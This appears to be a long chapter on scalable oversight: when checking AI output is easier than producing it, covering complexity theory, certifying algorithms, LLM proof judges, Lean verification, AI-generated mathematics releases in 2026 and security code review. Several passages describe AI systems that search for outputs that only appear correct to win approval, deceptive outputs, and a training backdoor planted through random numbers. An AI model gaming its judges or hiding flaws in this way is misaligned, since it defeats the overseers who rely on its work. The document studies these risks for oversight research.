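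Producing a certificate is still difficult for large primes in general, because it requires factoring the number just below the prime. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published a method that tests any number for primality in a reasonable number of steps without a certificate. New mathematics made the criterion easier to check without changing the meaning of "prime".

### NP and co-NP

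A type of yes/no question about an input, such as "is this number composite?", belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short witness that a computer can check quickly, and to co-NP if every "no" has one. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. Neither definition requires the witness to be quick to find.

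Compositeness is in NP because a pair of factors proves that a number is composite, and it is also in co-NP because Pratt's certificates prove that a number is prime.

For DeepSeek's trip-planning tasks, the question "does any plan satisfy these rules?" is in NP because a plan that satisfies them proves the answer is "yes", and the judge can check it quickly. A "no" is harder to confirm because the judge may have to try every combination. For problems of this general sort, nobody knows a kind of short proof that would work for every "no", and most researchers think none exists, which is the conjecture that NP and co-NP are different classes.

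These classes describe whole families of inputs, including the most difficult ones, so a particular "no" can still be easy to check. If every hotel in Hangzhou costs more than the traveller's entire budget, a single price list rules out all the plans. The conjecture gives a supervisor reason to doubt that every absence claim of a certain type will be easy to check, but it doesn't show that a given claim is hard to check.

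### Programs that prove their answers

Programmers can write programs that return a witness with each answer. In the scheme that McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) describe in *Certifying Algorithms*, the user supplies an input $x$ and receives an answer $y$ and a witness $w$. A separate and usually much simpler program, the checker, then confirms that $w$ proves $y$ is the right answer for $x$.

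Their introductory example is testing whether a graph is two-colourable. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some pairs of them, and it is two-colourable if you can paint each point red or green so that every line joins a red point to a green one. An ordinary program answers only yes or no, and the user has to trust the answer. A certifying program supports a "yes" with the colouring and a "no" with a closed loop that has an odd number of lines.

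An odd loop proves that the colouring is impossible because the colours would have to alternate around it. In a loop of five lines, the points would go red, green, red, green, red, and the fifth line would join the last point to the first, which is also red.

The program finds its witness while colouring the points. It paints a starting point red, that point's neighbours green, their unpainted neighbours red, and so on, recording the neighbour from which it reached each point. If a line joins two points of the same colour, the program traces both points back to the start. The lengths of the two paths are both even or both odd, so together they have an even number of lines, and the line between the two points makes the total odd.

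The user only has to see that an odd loop rules out a two-colouring. Only the programmer needs the much harder theorem that every graph without a two-colouring contains an odd loop, to be sure that the program can always find a witness.

Witnesses can also support the claim that no better answer exists. Suppose a charity wants to send out as many pairs of volunteers as possible, and each pair must include a Portuguese speaker. If only two volunteers speak Portuguese, the charity can't send more than two pairs, however many volunteers it has. A judge can confirm this without trying all the pairings. In 1965, the mathematician Jack Edmonds published a method that finds the largest set of pairs in any graph, along with a witness of this sort. His witnesses can also include odd-sized groups, such as five people who will work only with one another and so can form at most two pairs.

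A bug convinced McConnell and colleagues of the need for witnesses. Two of them, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, maintained a software library called LEDA. In 1991 they added a program to test whether a graph is planar, meaning it can be drawn on a flat sheet without any lines crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had declared non-planar, along with a drawing of it in which no lines crossed. The published method behind the program was correct, which was partly why users had trusted the program, but the code contained a mistake that took Mehlhorn and Näher some days to find.

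The program already supplied a drawing whenever it answered "yes". Mehlhorn and Näher changed it so that it also justified a "no". They used a theorem by Kazimierz Kuratowski, who proved that every non-planar graph contains one of two small graphs, possibly with extra points along the lines. One has five points, all joined to each other. The other has two groups of three points, with each point joined to all three in the opposite group. The program can output the part of the graph that has one of these forms, and a checker can verify it.

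It is easier to check that a program's answer is correct for one input than that the program is correct for every possible input. The easier criterion is usually enough for a user who only wants the answer. A supervisor can apply the same idea to an AI system by asking for a witness with each output, meaning evidence that can be used to check that output. The supervisor then doesn't have to judge whether the system is reliable in general.

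McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms, but for many problems nobody has found one. They also stress that the user has to understand why the witness proves the answer, even if the checker is simple.

### Rice's theorem and particular programs

Some criteria concern what a program does when it runs, such as whether it ever returns a wrong answer. In 1951 the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of this kind, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem does not cover criteria such as the number of lines of code, which anyone can count.

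The proof builds on Alan Turing's earlier result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will halt or run forever. Suppose someone had a perfect detector for programs that square numbers. To find out whether some program A halts, they could write a new program that takes a number, runs A, and then squares the number. The new program squares numbers only if A halts, so they could use the detector to find out whether A halts. Since no procedure can do that for every A, the perfect detector can't exist. The same argument works for other behavioural properties.

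Rice's theorem rules out a method that is right about all programs, but it doesn't rule out analyzing a particular one. A program that only prints "hello" obviously halts, and a good programmer can establish much more than that about many useful programs.

Supervisors can also choose which programs to accept. They can require code in a restricted style that makes the property easy to confirm, or ask for a proof that a computer can check. They can also use a tool that accepts a program only if it can prove that the program has the property. Such a tool will reject some programs that have the property, but if it works as designed, it will never accept one that lacks it. Many programming languages use this strategy. Before a program runs, the compiler checks that it will never do things like multiply a number by a name, and rejects any program for which it can't establish this.

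Some individual programs are still hard to judge. For example, a short program could search every possible proof from the standard axioms of arithmetic and halt if it finds a contradiction. Mathematicians are confident that it would run forever, but Kurt Gödel showed that if the axioms are consistent, nobody can prove from the axioms alone that it never halts. A supervisor who asked for a program that never halts would do better to reject this one and ask for a simpler one.

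### The dispute over checking and producing

How much such cases matter for AI depends on how reliably checking work is easier than producing it. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, calls this "a very general principle that holds across many domains". Football fans can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and customers can compare smartphones they could never build. If he is right, people can leave AI systems to produce research and concentrate on the easier work of evaluating it.

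His most detailed example is peer review at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Writing a paper typically takes over 1,000 hours, while four reviewers might spend 12 hours on it in total. Yet when two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject. Much of that agreement could be due to chance. If a conference accepts a quarter of its papers, two committees choosing at random would agree 62.5% of the time, because both would reject most papers. And as with judge models, agreement between reviewers doesn't show that they are right.

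Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, gives the example of a person reading a large body of code, who will miss many bugs. If a second AI model points to a line and gives an input that makes it fail, the person can confirm the bug much more easily than they could have found it. "This code has a bug" is an existence claim, and the failing input is its witness. Leike acknowledges that the person and the model together might still not find every bug. His example gives good support to the idea that people can easily confirm bugs once somebody has found them, but much less to the idea that they can confirm there are none.

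The AI researcher Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that some tasks are much quicker to check than to do, while others take as long or longer to check. A finished Sudoku takes much less time to check than to solve. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people in general.

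Wei also points out that people can make checking easier by preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests. This requires somebody to know the right answers or think of the right tests, which is harder for superhuman outputs.

He also proposes a "verifier's law", that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He thinks a task is easy to train on when everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked. He thinks all five conditions hold for a task given to AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better solutions by repeatedly guessing and checking. The task is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. A program can easily check that the 11 hexagons fit inside a proposed outer hexagon, and can tell which of two arrangements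 is smaller. But that no smaller arrangement exists is an absence claim, which the program can't settle by checking a single arrangement. The system can therefore improve its answer steadily without anyone knowing when it has found the best one.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects to using NP as evidence that checking is generally easier than solving, because NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is the task "write a program that halts". Such a program is easy to write, but no procedure can tell for every program whether it halts.

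This example works largely because the producer chooses the program. She can pick one she understands, while the judge may receive any program. If she had to say whether someone else's program halts, she would be in the same position as the judge. When the question is fixed in advance, checking an answer is never harder than finding it, since the judge can ignore the answer and solve the question from scratch. But a weaker judge often can't solve the question alone.

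One reply to Wentworth is that an overseer judges particular outputs and can reject any that are hard to check. If someone asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that is 6.0000001 inches, they don't need to buy a precise instrument, because they can ask for a taller pile. Likewise, an overseer can send back any program that doesn't obviously halt.

This answer works for outputs that the judge recognises as doubtful, though the judge will reject some good work and the system will have to try again. It doesn't help with an output that looks clearly fine but isn't, because the judge has no reason to reject it. Wentworth mainly worries that a system under pressure to win approval will in effect search for such outputs.

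Defenders of checking respond that somebody else can point out the trick. In one contest, people write programs in the language C that look innocent but secretly misbehave. One defender found that laypeople could recognise the tricks in its entries fairly quickly after someone had explained them. Wentworth answers that a trick good enough to fool everybody would never become a known example, so the lack of examples proves little. He adds that juries are often unreliable even though each side's lawyer has pointed out the flaws in the other's case. The defender replies that researchers can use evidence as well as argument. They can measure how long known flaws take to confirm, and anyone who claims to have found a security hole can demonstrate it by breaking in.

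The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. Leike himself lists exceptions in his 2022 essay. He thinks outputs made to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. He also mentions that someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden weakness in a model, which a reviewer who hasn't heard of this attack would miss in the training code. And when code is too dangerous to run, he says, rewriting it could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. The two sides still disagree about how often strong systems will produce faults that nobody finds, or that a judge can't recognise even after an explanation. Complexity theory can't answer that, and the answer probably varies by kind of work.

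### One website, two criteria

Wei's best-known example shows that the difficulty of checking work depends heavily on the criterion the judge applies. A team of engineers needs years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but he says that any layperson can quickly verify that the site works. A tester can open an account, upload a photo and see whether it appears on a friend's screen. One success is enough to establish a claim such as "a user can post a photo".

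Now suppose the criterion is "no attacker can get in". The code is the same, and the tester understands the new criterion just as well. But this criterion covers everything anyone could send to the site, in any order, including messages no ordinary user would think of. An afternoon of posting photos provides almost no evidence about those. A single break-in would prove the criterion false, but a day without one would not prove it true.

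A layperson can confirm that a site worked in the ways they tried. If "the site works" also means that it will keep working with a million people online, or on every kind of phone, they haven't verified it. Their check may be enough for a shopper choosing between two photo apps, but it isn't enough for a bank.

### Features that make a criterion checkable

It is possible to predict roughly how hard a clear criterion will be to check by asking what evidence would settle it and what the judge would have to do with that evidence. The table compares six examples:

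| Criterion | Possible witness | Where the evidence is | Cases to cover | What the judge must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8051 is composite | 83 and 97 | On the page | One | How to multiply |
| 8053 is prime | A Pratt certificate | On the page | The certificate's lines, or 24 primes | Why the certificate works, or how to divide |
| A user can post a photo | A successful post | On the screen | One | How to use a phone |
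| No attacker can get in | None for most sites | In the code and everything it connects to | Every possible attack | Computer security |
| The painkiller is safe for this patient | None in the answer itself | In medical research and the patient's records | One patient, over several weeks | How the drugs interact |
| The diet is good for people in general | None that is quick | In people's later health | A varied population | Medicine and statistics |

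A witness helps mainly because it can save the judge from repeating the producer's work. A judge who is given the factors of 8051 doesn't have to look for them. When the claim is that something is absent, a witness usually depends on a theorem that lets the judge check a small object instead of doing a long search. Medicine and law rarely have such theorems.

A criterion is also easier to check when the evidence is local, meaning that the judge can find it in or near the output. A judge who rereads an answer about warfarin won't learn anything about paracetamol that the answer leaves out. Similarly, careful readers of a scientific paper may catch faulty statistics, but they can't tell from the text whether the samples were contaminated.

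A tester can check every case only if there are few enough to get through, and a finite number can still be too many. A program that takes one whole number from 0 to 255 has 256 possible inputs, and a tester can try them all. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10^38. Intel once sold a version of its Pentium chip that got some divisions wrong because a lookup table in the hardware was incomplete. Testing every division would have been impractical, but a user who doubted one answer could have multiplied it by the divisor and compared the result with the original number.

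Finally, the judge needs enough background knowledge to see what the evidence proves. Someone who has never learned about remainders could run the calculations for 8053 on a computer and still not know whether they show that it is prime. Missing knowledge can make a criterion uncheckable even when everything else is favourable, as when a judge can't follow the steps of a long proof.

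## Checking that a proof is valid

The validity of a proof seems like an ideal criterion for a weaker judge. Mathematicians broadly agree on what it means, and a proof has a limited number of steps, all on the page. The judge doesn't have to follow patients for several weeks or imagine every possible attack. If understanding a criterion were ever enough to apply it, it should be enough here.

Clear criteria are nearly enough for a weaker judge to check a fully written-out proof. Each line is an axiom, a definition, an assumption, or something that follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. For example, one rule allows the line "B" after the lines "A" and "if A, then B". To check a line, the judge only has to look at it and the lines it cites. A patient clerk who didn't know what the theorem was about could do this, and a computer can do it faster.

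Mathematicians hardly ever write proofs like that, because the proofs would be far too long to read. In *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell needed several hundred pages to reach 1 + 1 = 2. An ordinary proof leaves out whatever its intended readers can supply. The argument that a Pratt certificate proves 8053 is prime, for instance, relies on the claim that the smallest positive exponent at which a power of 2 leaves a remainder of 1 must divide 8052. A number theorist accepts that at a glance. Written out, the missing steps are:

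1. Call the smallest exponent $d$. Divide 8052 by $d$ to get a quotient $q$ and a remainder $r$ that is smaller than $d$.
2. Then $2^{8052} = (2^d)^q \times 2^r$.
3. Both $2^{8052}$ and $(2^d)^q$ leave a remainder of 1 on division by 8053, so $2^r$ does too.
4. No positive exponent smaller than $d$ has this property, so $r$ is 0 and $d$ divides 8052.

A judge who can't fill in the steps a proof leaves out can't tell whether those steps are routine or false, because the written proof looks the same in both cases.

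Skipped steps also make "valid" a less precise criterion. Calling an ordinary proof valid means roughly that a competent expert could fill every gap, but experts can disagree about how large a gap an author may leave.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space (exactly π/√18). The mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, completed with his student Samuel Ferguson. It consisted of about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of computer programs, data and results. The text reduced the infinitely many possible arrangements to several thousand cases, and the programs checked those cases by solving about 100,000 optimisation problems.

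The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed 12 referees to check Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. They were among the most qualified judges in the world, and they knew exactly what "valid" meant. After four years, the panel's leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all of the computer calculations. The journal's editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy and would not be able to certify the proof in the future either. The *Annals* published it in 2005 anyway.

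Hales had by then started a project to write out the whole proof in a form a computer could check. His team finished in 2014, after 11 years, and he and 21 co-authors published the result in 2017. Checking one group of inequalities took about 5,000 hours of processor time. The team had reworked the mathematics during the project, so the computer confirmed a revised proof rather than the text the referees had struggled with.

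Anyone who wants to rely on the computer's verdict now has much less to read. The formal theorem describes a packing as a set $V$ of points at least 2 apart, which are the centres of spheres of radius 1. It then claims that for every packing there is a constant $c$ such that, for every $r \ge 1$,

$$\text{number of points of } V \text{ within distance } r \text{ of the origin} \;\le\; \frac{\pi r^3}{\sqrt{18}} + c\,r^2$$

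Each small sphere has volume $4\pi/3$ and a ball of radius $r$ has volume $4\pi r^3/3$, so the spheres fill a share of the ball roughly equal to the number of points divided by $r^3$. Dividing the right-hand side by $r^3$ gives $\pi/\sqrt{18} + c/r$, and $c/r$ approaches zero as the ball grows, so a reader can see that the formula expresses Kepler's claim.

### Model judges on competition proofs

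Eleven years per proof is too slow for training an AI system, which needs verdicts on thousands of attempts. Developers have therefore tried using models to judge ordinary written proofs. Several groups have measured how well this works by having human experts grade the same proofs.

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had three of the strongest models of the time solve 80 recent problems from mathematics olympiads and similar contests. Mathematicians then labelled all 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions, which took over 500 hours. They marked 780 steps wrong, counting any step that contained a mistake, depended on an earlier mistake, or used a result without enough justification.

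Pandit and colleagues had 29 models judge the same steps, and the weaker ones marked nearly every step correct. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the correct steps and about 86% of the wrong ones, according to figures calculated from two published averages of its accuracy on each kind. The best judge, GPT-5, averaged 86.5% accuracy across correct and wrong steps, where guessing would give 50%. A model that Alibaba's Qwen team trained specifically to check mathematical steps scored 78.3 at finding the first error on an older, easier benchmark and 37.3 on Pandit and colleagues' benchmark.

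Judges grade proofs more accurately when they have the solution. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts score 435 model-written proofs from 0 to 7, then had six models do the same with different amounts of help. Given only the problem and the proof, OpenAI's o3 was off by 1.68 points on average and usually scored too high. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, its average error fell to 0.96 points and it no longer tended to score too high. DeepSeek-R1 without either aid was off by 2.84 points, mostly upwards. ProofGrader, the best combination the team found, averages several runs of a strong model with both aids and is off by 0.93 points.

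These are good results for competition problems, which already have solutions. They depend largely on a reference answer, as do the gains from Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics, and open problems don't have one.

Even with the marking scheme, ProofGrader has a weakness that Ma and colleagues call "appearance of completeness". A proof that mirrors the scheme can score well even if its central claim is false. In the scheme for one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a solution earns 1 point for simplifying the problem, 2 for showing that two polynomials share a zero coefficient, 2 for deducing that a third has two zero coefficients in a row, and 2 for proving that such a polynomial can't have all its roots real and distinct. A solution could have a heading for each step and still get the last one wrong. The scheme caps the score at 5 if that last proof is flawed, but the judge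 can only apply the cap if it notices the flaw.

Google DeepMind built a similar automatic grader for IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found that the grader's scores for different models correlated highly with those of human experts. They still used human marks for all their main results, because they did not consider automatic graders a perfect substitute. A high correlation mainly shows that the grader can rank models, since a grader that marked every proof one point too high would still correlate perfectly with the experts.

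Luong and colleagues released 1,000 human-marked proofs sorted into four roughly equal groups: correct, almost correct, partial and incorrect. A grader that guessed at random would be right about a quarter of the time. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 olympiad, got only 50% accuracy when grading olympiad proofs. Matching final answers to a key is far easier. Google's automatic grader for this task agreed with people on 517 of 525 correct answers and 274 of 275 wrong ones.

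A judge that marks one kind of proof accurately may be less accurate on another, even when the mathematics is easy for it. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models mark answers to secondary-school exam questions that such models can solve almost perfectly. Gemini 3 Pro's mark differed from the expert's by two points or more on 12.8% of answers written by other models and 28.7% of answers written by pupils. A second human marker, who checked 50 of the pupils' answers, never differed from the expert by that much.

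### The best verifiers of 2026

Newer models are better judges, though some still accept most of the bad proofs they see. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, collected 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems, some as hard as the exams that doctoral students have to pass. Experts decided whether each was valid. Unlike the Hard2Verify labellers, they forgave slips that a small correction would fix and failed a proof only for an error that broke the argument. In the terms of false acceptance and false rejection, the results for five of the models were:

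| Judge | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for a sound reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 26.7% | 21.1% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 51.0% | 6.0% | 39.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.3% | 4.8% | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% | 35.0% |

The last column counts only rejections whose explanation agreed with the experts' analysis. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs but gave a sound reason for only 55.1%, so some of its correct verdicts were partly luck. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked second at writing proofs for undergraduate problems, yet it accepted more invalid proofs than any other model tested.

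If GPT-5.5 wrote 100 proofs of the harder problems, about 49 would be valid. If it also judged them and made errors at the rates in the table, it would accept about 39 valid proofs and 14 invalid ones, so about a quarter of the accepted proofs would be wrong. This estimate is probably somewhat pessimistic, because Kong and colleagues chose plausible proofs on which an automatic judge kept changing its verdict.

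They then trained a judge, starting from a model that accepted 61.3% of invalid proofs. The training data were about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 flawed proofs that models had repaired using the experts' corrections. The judge reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it finds the proof valid every time. On proofs held back from training, it scored 82.1 on a measure that combines both accuracies, well above GPT-5.5's score. But experts first had to judge the training proofs correctly.

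Barkallah and colleagues improved a judge by having a model rewrite a proof as separate blocks, each stating its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them. The model then checks one block at a time and can ignore the rest. In one olympiad solution, an earlier block had shown that a set $S$ can't contain both a number $d$ and its negative. A later block treated this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in $S$ have the same sign, but {1, −2} is a counterexample. This mistake is hard to spot in a long text, but much easier to spot when the earlier conclusion is right beside the step that misuses it.

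The small model GPT-5.4 mini, run eight times with this method, found about 90% of the wrong steps on Hard2Verify. Eight runs with a plain prompt did about as well, so the very weak results from 2025 are out of date for judge models checking competition proofs. However, additional runs can only add objections, and some will be to good steps. The blocks reduced these false alarms and helped most with longer work. On 100 research papers with 109 errors that their authors later corrected, the method found considerably more of the errors than the plain prompt.

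### Proofs on unfamiliar mathematics

First Proof, a challenge mathematicians set for AI systems in early 2026, provides a small research-level test. Its ten problems came from the mathematicians' own work. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that for such problems "correctness is hard to establish without expert review".

In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) collected 21 proofs connected with the challenge. Experts had definitively judged all 21 and found 10 invalid. A model that read each proof as a whole caught the errors in 8 of those 10. The two it missed used careful arguments to present false claims about areas of mathematics where its knowledge was weak. A judge with such a gap can't check the claims, and confident, well-organised writing gives no sign that they are false.

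Sun then had the model expand each step and say whether each fact came from the proof itself, the published literature or basic background. Any outside theorem needed a precise citation or its own proof. With these instructions, the model rejected all 10 invalid proofs but also failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid ones. One of those three treats a certain group as "linear", which roughly means that matrices can represent it. Specialists assume this without saying so, but the general definition doesn't guarantee it, and the model did not fill the gap.

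Ten proofs is a very small sample. A judge that misses a quarter of invalid proofs would still catch all ten about once in 18 tries. The two errors that the first version missed are more informative than the totals, because they involved unfamiliar mathematics, which a weaker judge is likely to encounter when checking a stronger system's proofs.

### What Lean settles

The most widely discussed alternative is to make the AI system write the proof in a language that lets a computer check it, such as Lean, a programming language for mathematical definitions, theorems and proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from the axioms and definitions by fixed rules. Persuasive writing has no effect on the kernel, and it can check a proof even if no human can understand the ideas. The finished proof is a very long witness, and anyone can run the check again.

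The kernel might contain a bug, but people can guard against that by using several checkers. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture that is an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP question. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof passed three independently written checkers, though nobody had publicly documented a full review by human mathematicians.

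The kernel can't determine whether the formal theorem says what its author meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many primes and states it as follows:

$$\text{for every } n \text{ there is a } p \text{ such that } p \ge n \text{ and } p \text{ is prime}$$

This is a faithful translation. If the author types "or" instead of "and", the statement becomes trivial, because $p = n$ always satisfies it. Lean will accept a one-line proof, and a careless reader will think it has certified a theorem about primes.

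Subtler errors can come from the definitions. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different. A definition can also be so strict that nothing satisfies it, which makes any theorem about "all" such objects automatically true. And a proof may rely on an axiom that its author has added. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, but a person has to decide whether they are acceptable.

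To check a formal proof, a judge mainly needs to understand the theorem. Checking an ordinary proof also requires following the argument, which even a judge who understands the theorem perfectly may be unable to do. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results in August 2026 for which the model wrote its own Lean proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a reader checking the translation has twelve formal statements to read instead of 249 pages. However, each statement depends on definitions, and in a specialised field only a specialist may notice a wrong definition.

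In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of half of another famous problem, which is to give a rigorous foundation for Yang–Mills theory, the equations that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. The proof covers the existence of the theory but not the "mass gap", which is the other half of the problem. Five outside physicists spent about two weeks assessing it. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they checked whether the formalisation, about a million lines of code, matched the problem. Because they understood the problem, they could endorse the result even though they said of the 1,147-page written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it.

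A valid Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the argument in the accompanying paper is correct. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, with a paper and Lean code. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the code does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen nevertheless thinks the code accurately reflects a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A mathematician who trusts the paper because of the Lean proof is therefore relying on an argument that no machine has checked.

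### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

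The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting some of the claims. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits its own audit with finding the mistake, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Infobae's article, from late November, also reports that OpenAI had corrected other papers whose errors invalidated their conclusions.

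Only three of the 722 manuscripts have been withdrawn, but this doesn't establish a low error rate because not all of them have been checked. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that have no Lean verification. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). These are early impressions, and neither man claims to have confirmed the proofs line by line.

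Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve, which would help people estimate how many of the unformalised results are wrong. If the model failed on 3,600 problems and OpenAI's internal checks wrongly passed 2% of those failures, the release would contain 72 false results, about a fifth of the 372 results.

A different difficulty with the formalised results is that people may not understand a proof even when a computer has checked it. One of these results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is hard to compute approximate answers even slightly better than those current methods give. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof has a Lean certificate but that apparently no human had yet understood it. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, has long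 worked towards proving the conjecture. Her first reaction to the text was that much of it was unclear and didn't make sense. If she had refereed the proof from the text alone, she might well have sent it back.

Other readers had similar trouble. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said that if a stranger had emailed him some of the manuscripts, he would probably have deleted them. Poor writing is often a good reason to distrust a proof, because people who can't explain an argument frequently don't have one. Writing quality is a much less useful sign for a system that may explain a correct proof badly or a false one well.

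### The cost of a checked proof

A machine can now settle one part of a proof's validity, namely whether the conclusion follows from the stated axioms and definitions. Checking this for the Kepler conjecture took a large team 11 years. As recently as May 2026, Barkallah and colleagues wrote that formalising research mathematics could take experts months or years, even with considerable help from AI, partly because Lean's libraries don't yet contain many of the necessary definitions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI says its model found its Navier–Stokes solution in about 88 hours and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. If other laboratories can match that, a supervisor could reasonably require a formal version of any important proof, and could reward a model in training only for proofs that pass the kernel.

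Refusing proofs that haven't been formalised means discarding correct ones that nobody can formalise yet, which in October might have meant more than half of OpenAI's main results. It also doesn't help when a person needs to learn from a proof. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, and outside mathematicians checked the argument and wrote a 19-page companion paper. Few specialists could do that for hundreds of proofs arriving on the same day.

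Someone also has to keep reading the formal statements, which is easiest for famous problems. The Yang–Mills committee could compare the code with an official, human-written description of the problem. Some questions answered in the October release are so specific that mathematicians who spoke to *Scientific American* suspected the model had posed them itself. Such a question may have no earlier human statement to compare with the formal one. The judge would then have to work out from the code what the theorem claims and decide whether anyone wanted it proved.

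## Checking that code has no security flaws

The criterion "the code has no security flaws" covers everything that could happen when somebody runs the program. Even if the program is only three pages long, a judge can't finish by checking every line, as they could with a proof.

A security flaw is a weakness that lets someone break the rules a system's owner has set, such as "only the account holder can read these messages". The criterion claims that the rules always hold:

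$$\text{for every input } i, \text{ environment } e \text{ and attack } a, \text{ the rules hold when the program runs}$$

The inputs to a video player, for example, include damaged files and files that someone has built specifically to break it.

The environment is everything the program depends on, such as the operating system, the hardware and other people's code. A program that records customers' details in a log file may be harmless on a machine where only two administrators can read the log, but it leaks private data on one where the whole company can. A reviewer who has only the code can't tell which machine it will run on.

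Secure code must also withstand attacks that nobody has thought of yet. In 1991 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest designed MD5, an algorithm that turns any file into a short string called a hash. Programs compared hashes to tell whether someone had swapped one file for another. In 2004 a team led by Xiaoyun Wang showed how to make two different files with the same hash. A reviewer who approved such a program in 1992 had good reasons, and a closer reading would not have changed the verdict.

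No search can confirm a claim as broad as "this code has no security flaws", but researchers can plant flaws in a program, ask people to review it, and measure how often the reviewers find them.

### How many known flaws reviewers find

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. It had seven known flaws of three common types, and none of the developers found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so some of them may have done well partly because they were more willing to flag code as flawed.

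*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether better instructions help. The 150 participants, most with at least three years of professional experience, reviewed 160 lines of code that register new users of a website. The researchers had planted two flaws. The program wrote sensitive details about the user to a log file if the database returned an error. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, which is so fast to compute that a thief who steals the hashes can test guesses very quickly.

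Two security engineers had found both flaws beforehand. A sufficiently expert judge could therefore find these particular flaws by reading the code.

Braz and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to four groups. They did not mention security to one group. They asked the other three to look for security problems and gave two of those groups different checklists. One checklist had 22 questions adapted from a widely used industry list, and the other had 7, all relevant to this code. Both included questions that pointed to the planted flaws.

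| What the reviewers received | Found the log leak | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 1 of 33 | 7 of 33 |
| A request to look for security problems | 19 of 41 | 25 of 41 |
| The request and 22 questions | 16 of 35 | 20 of 35 |
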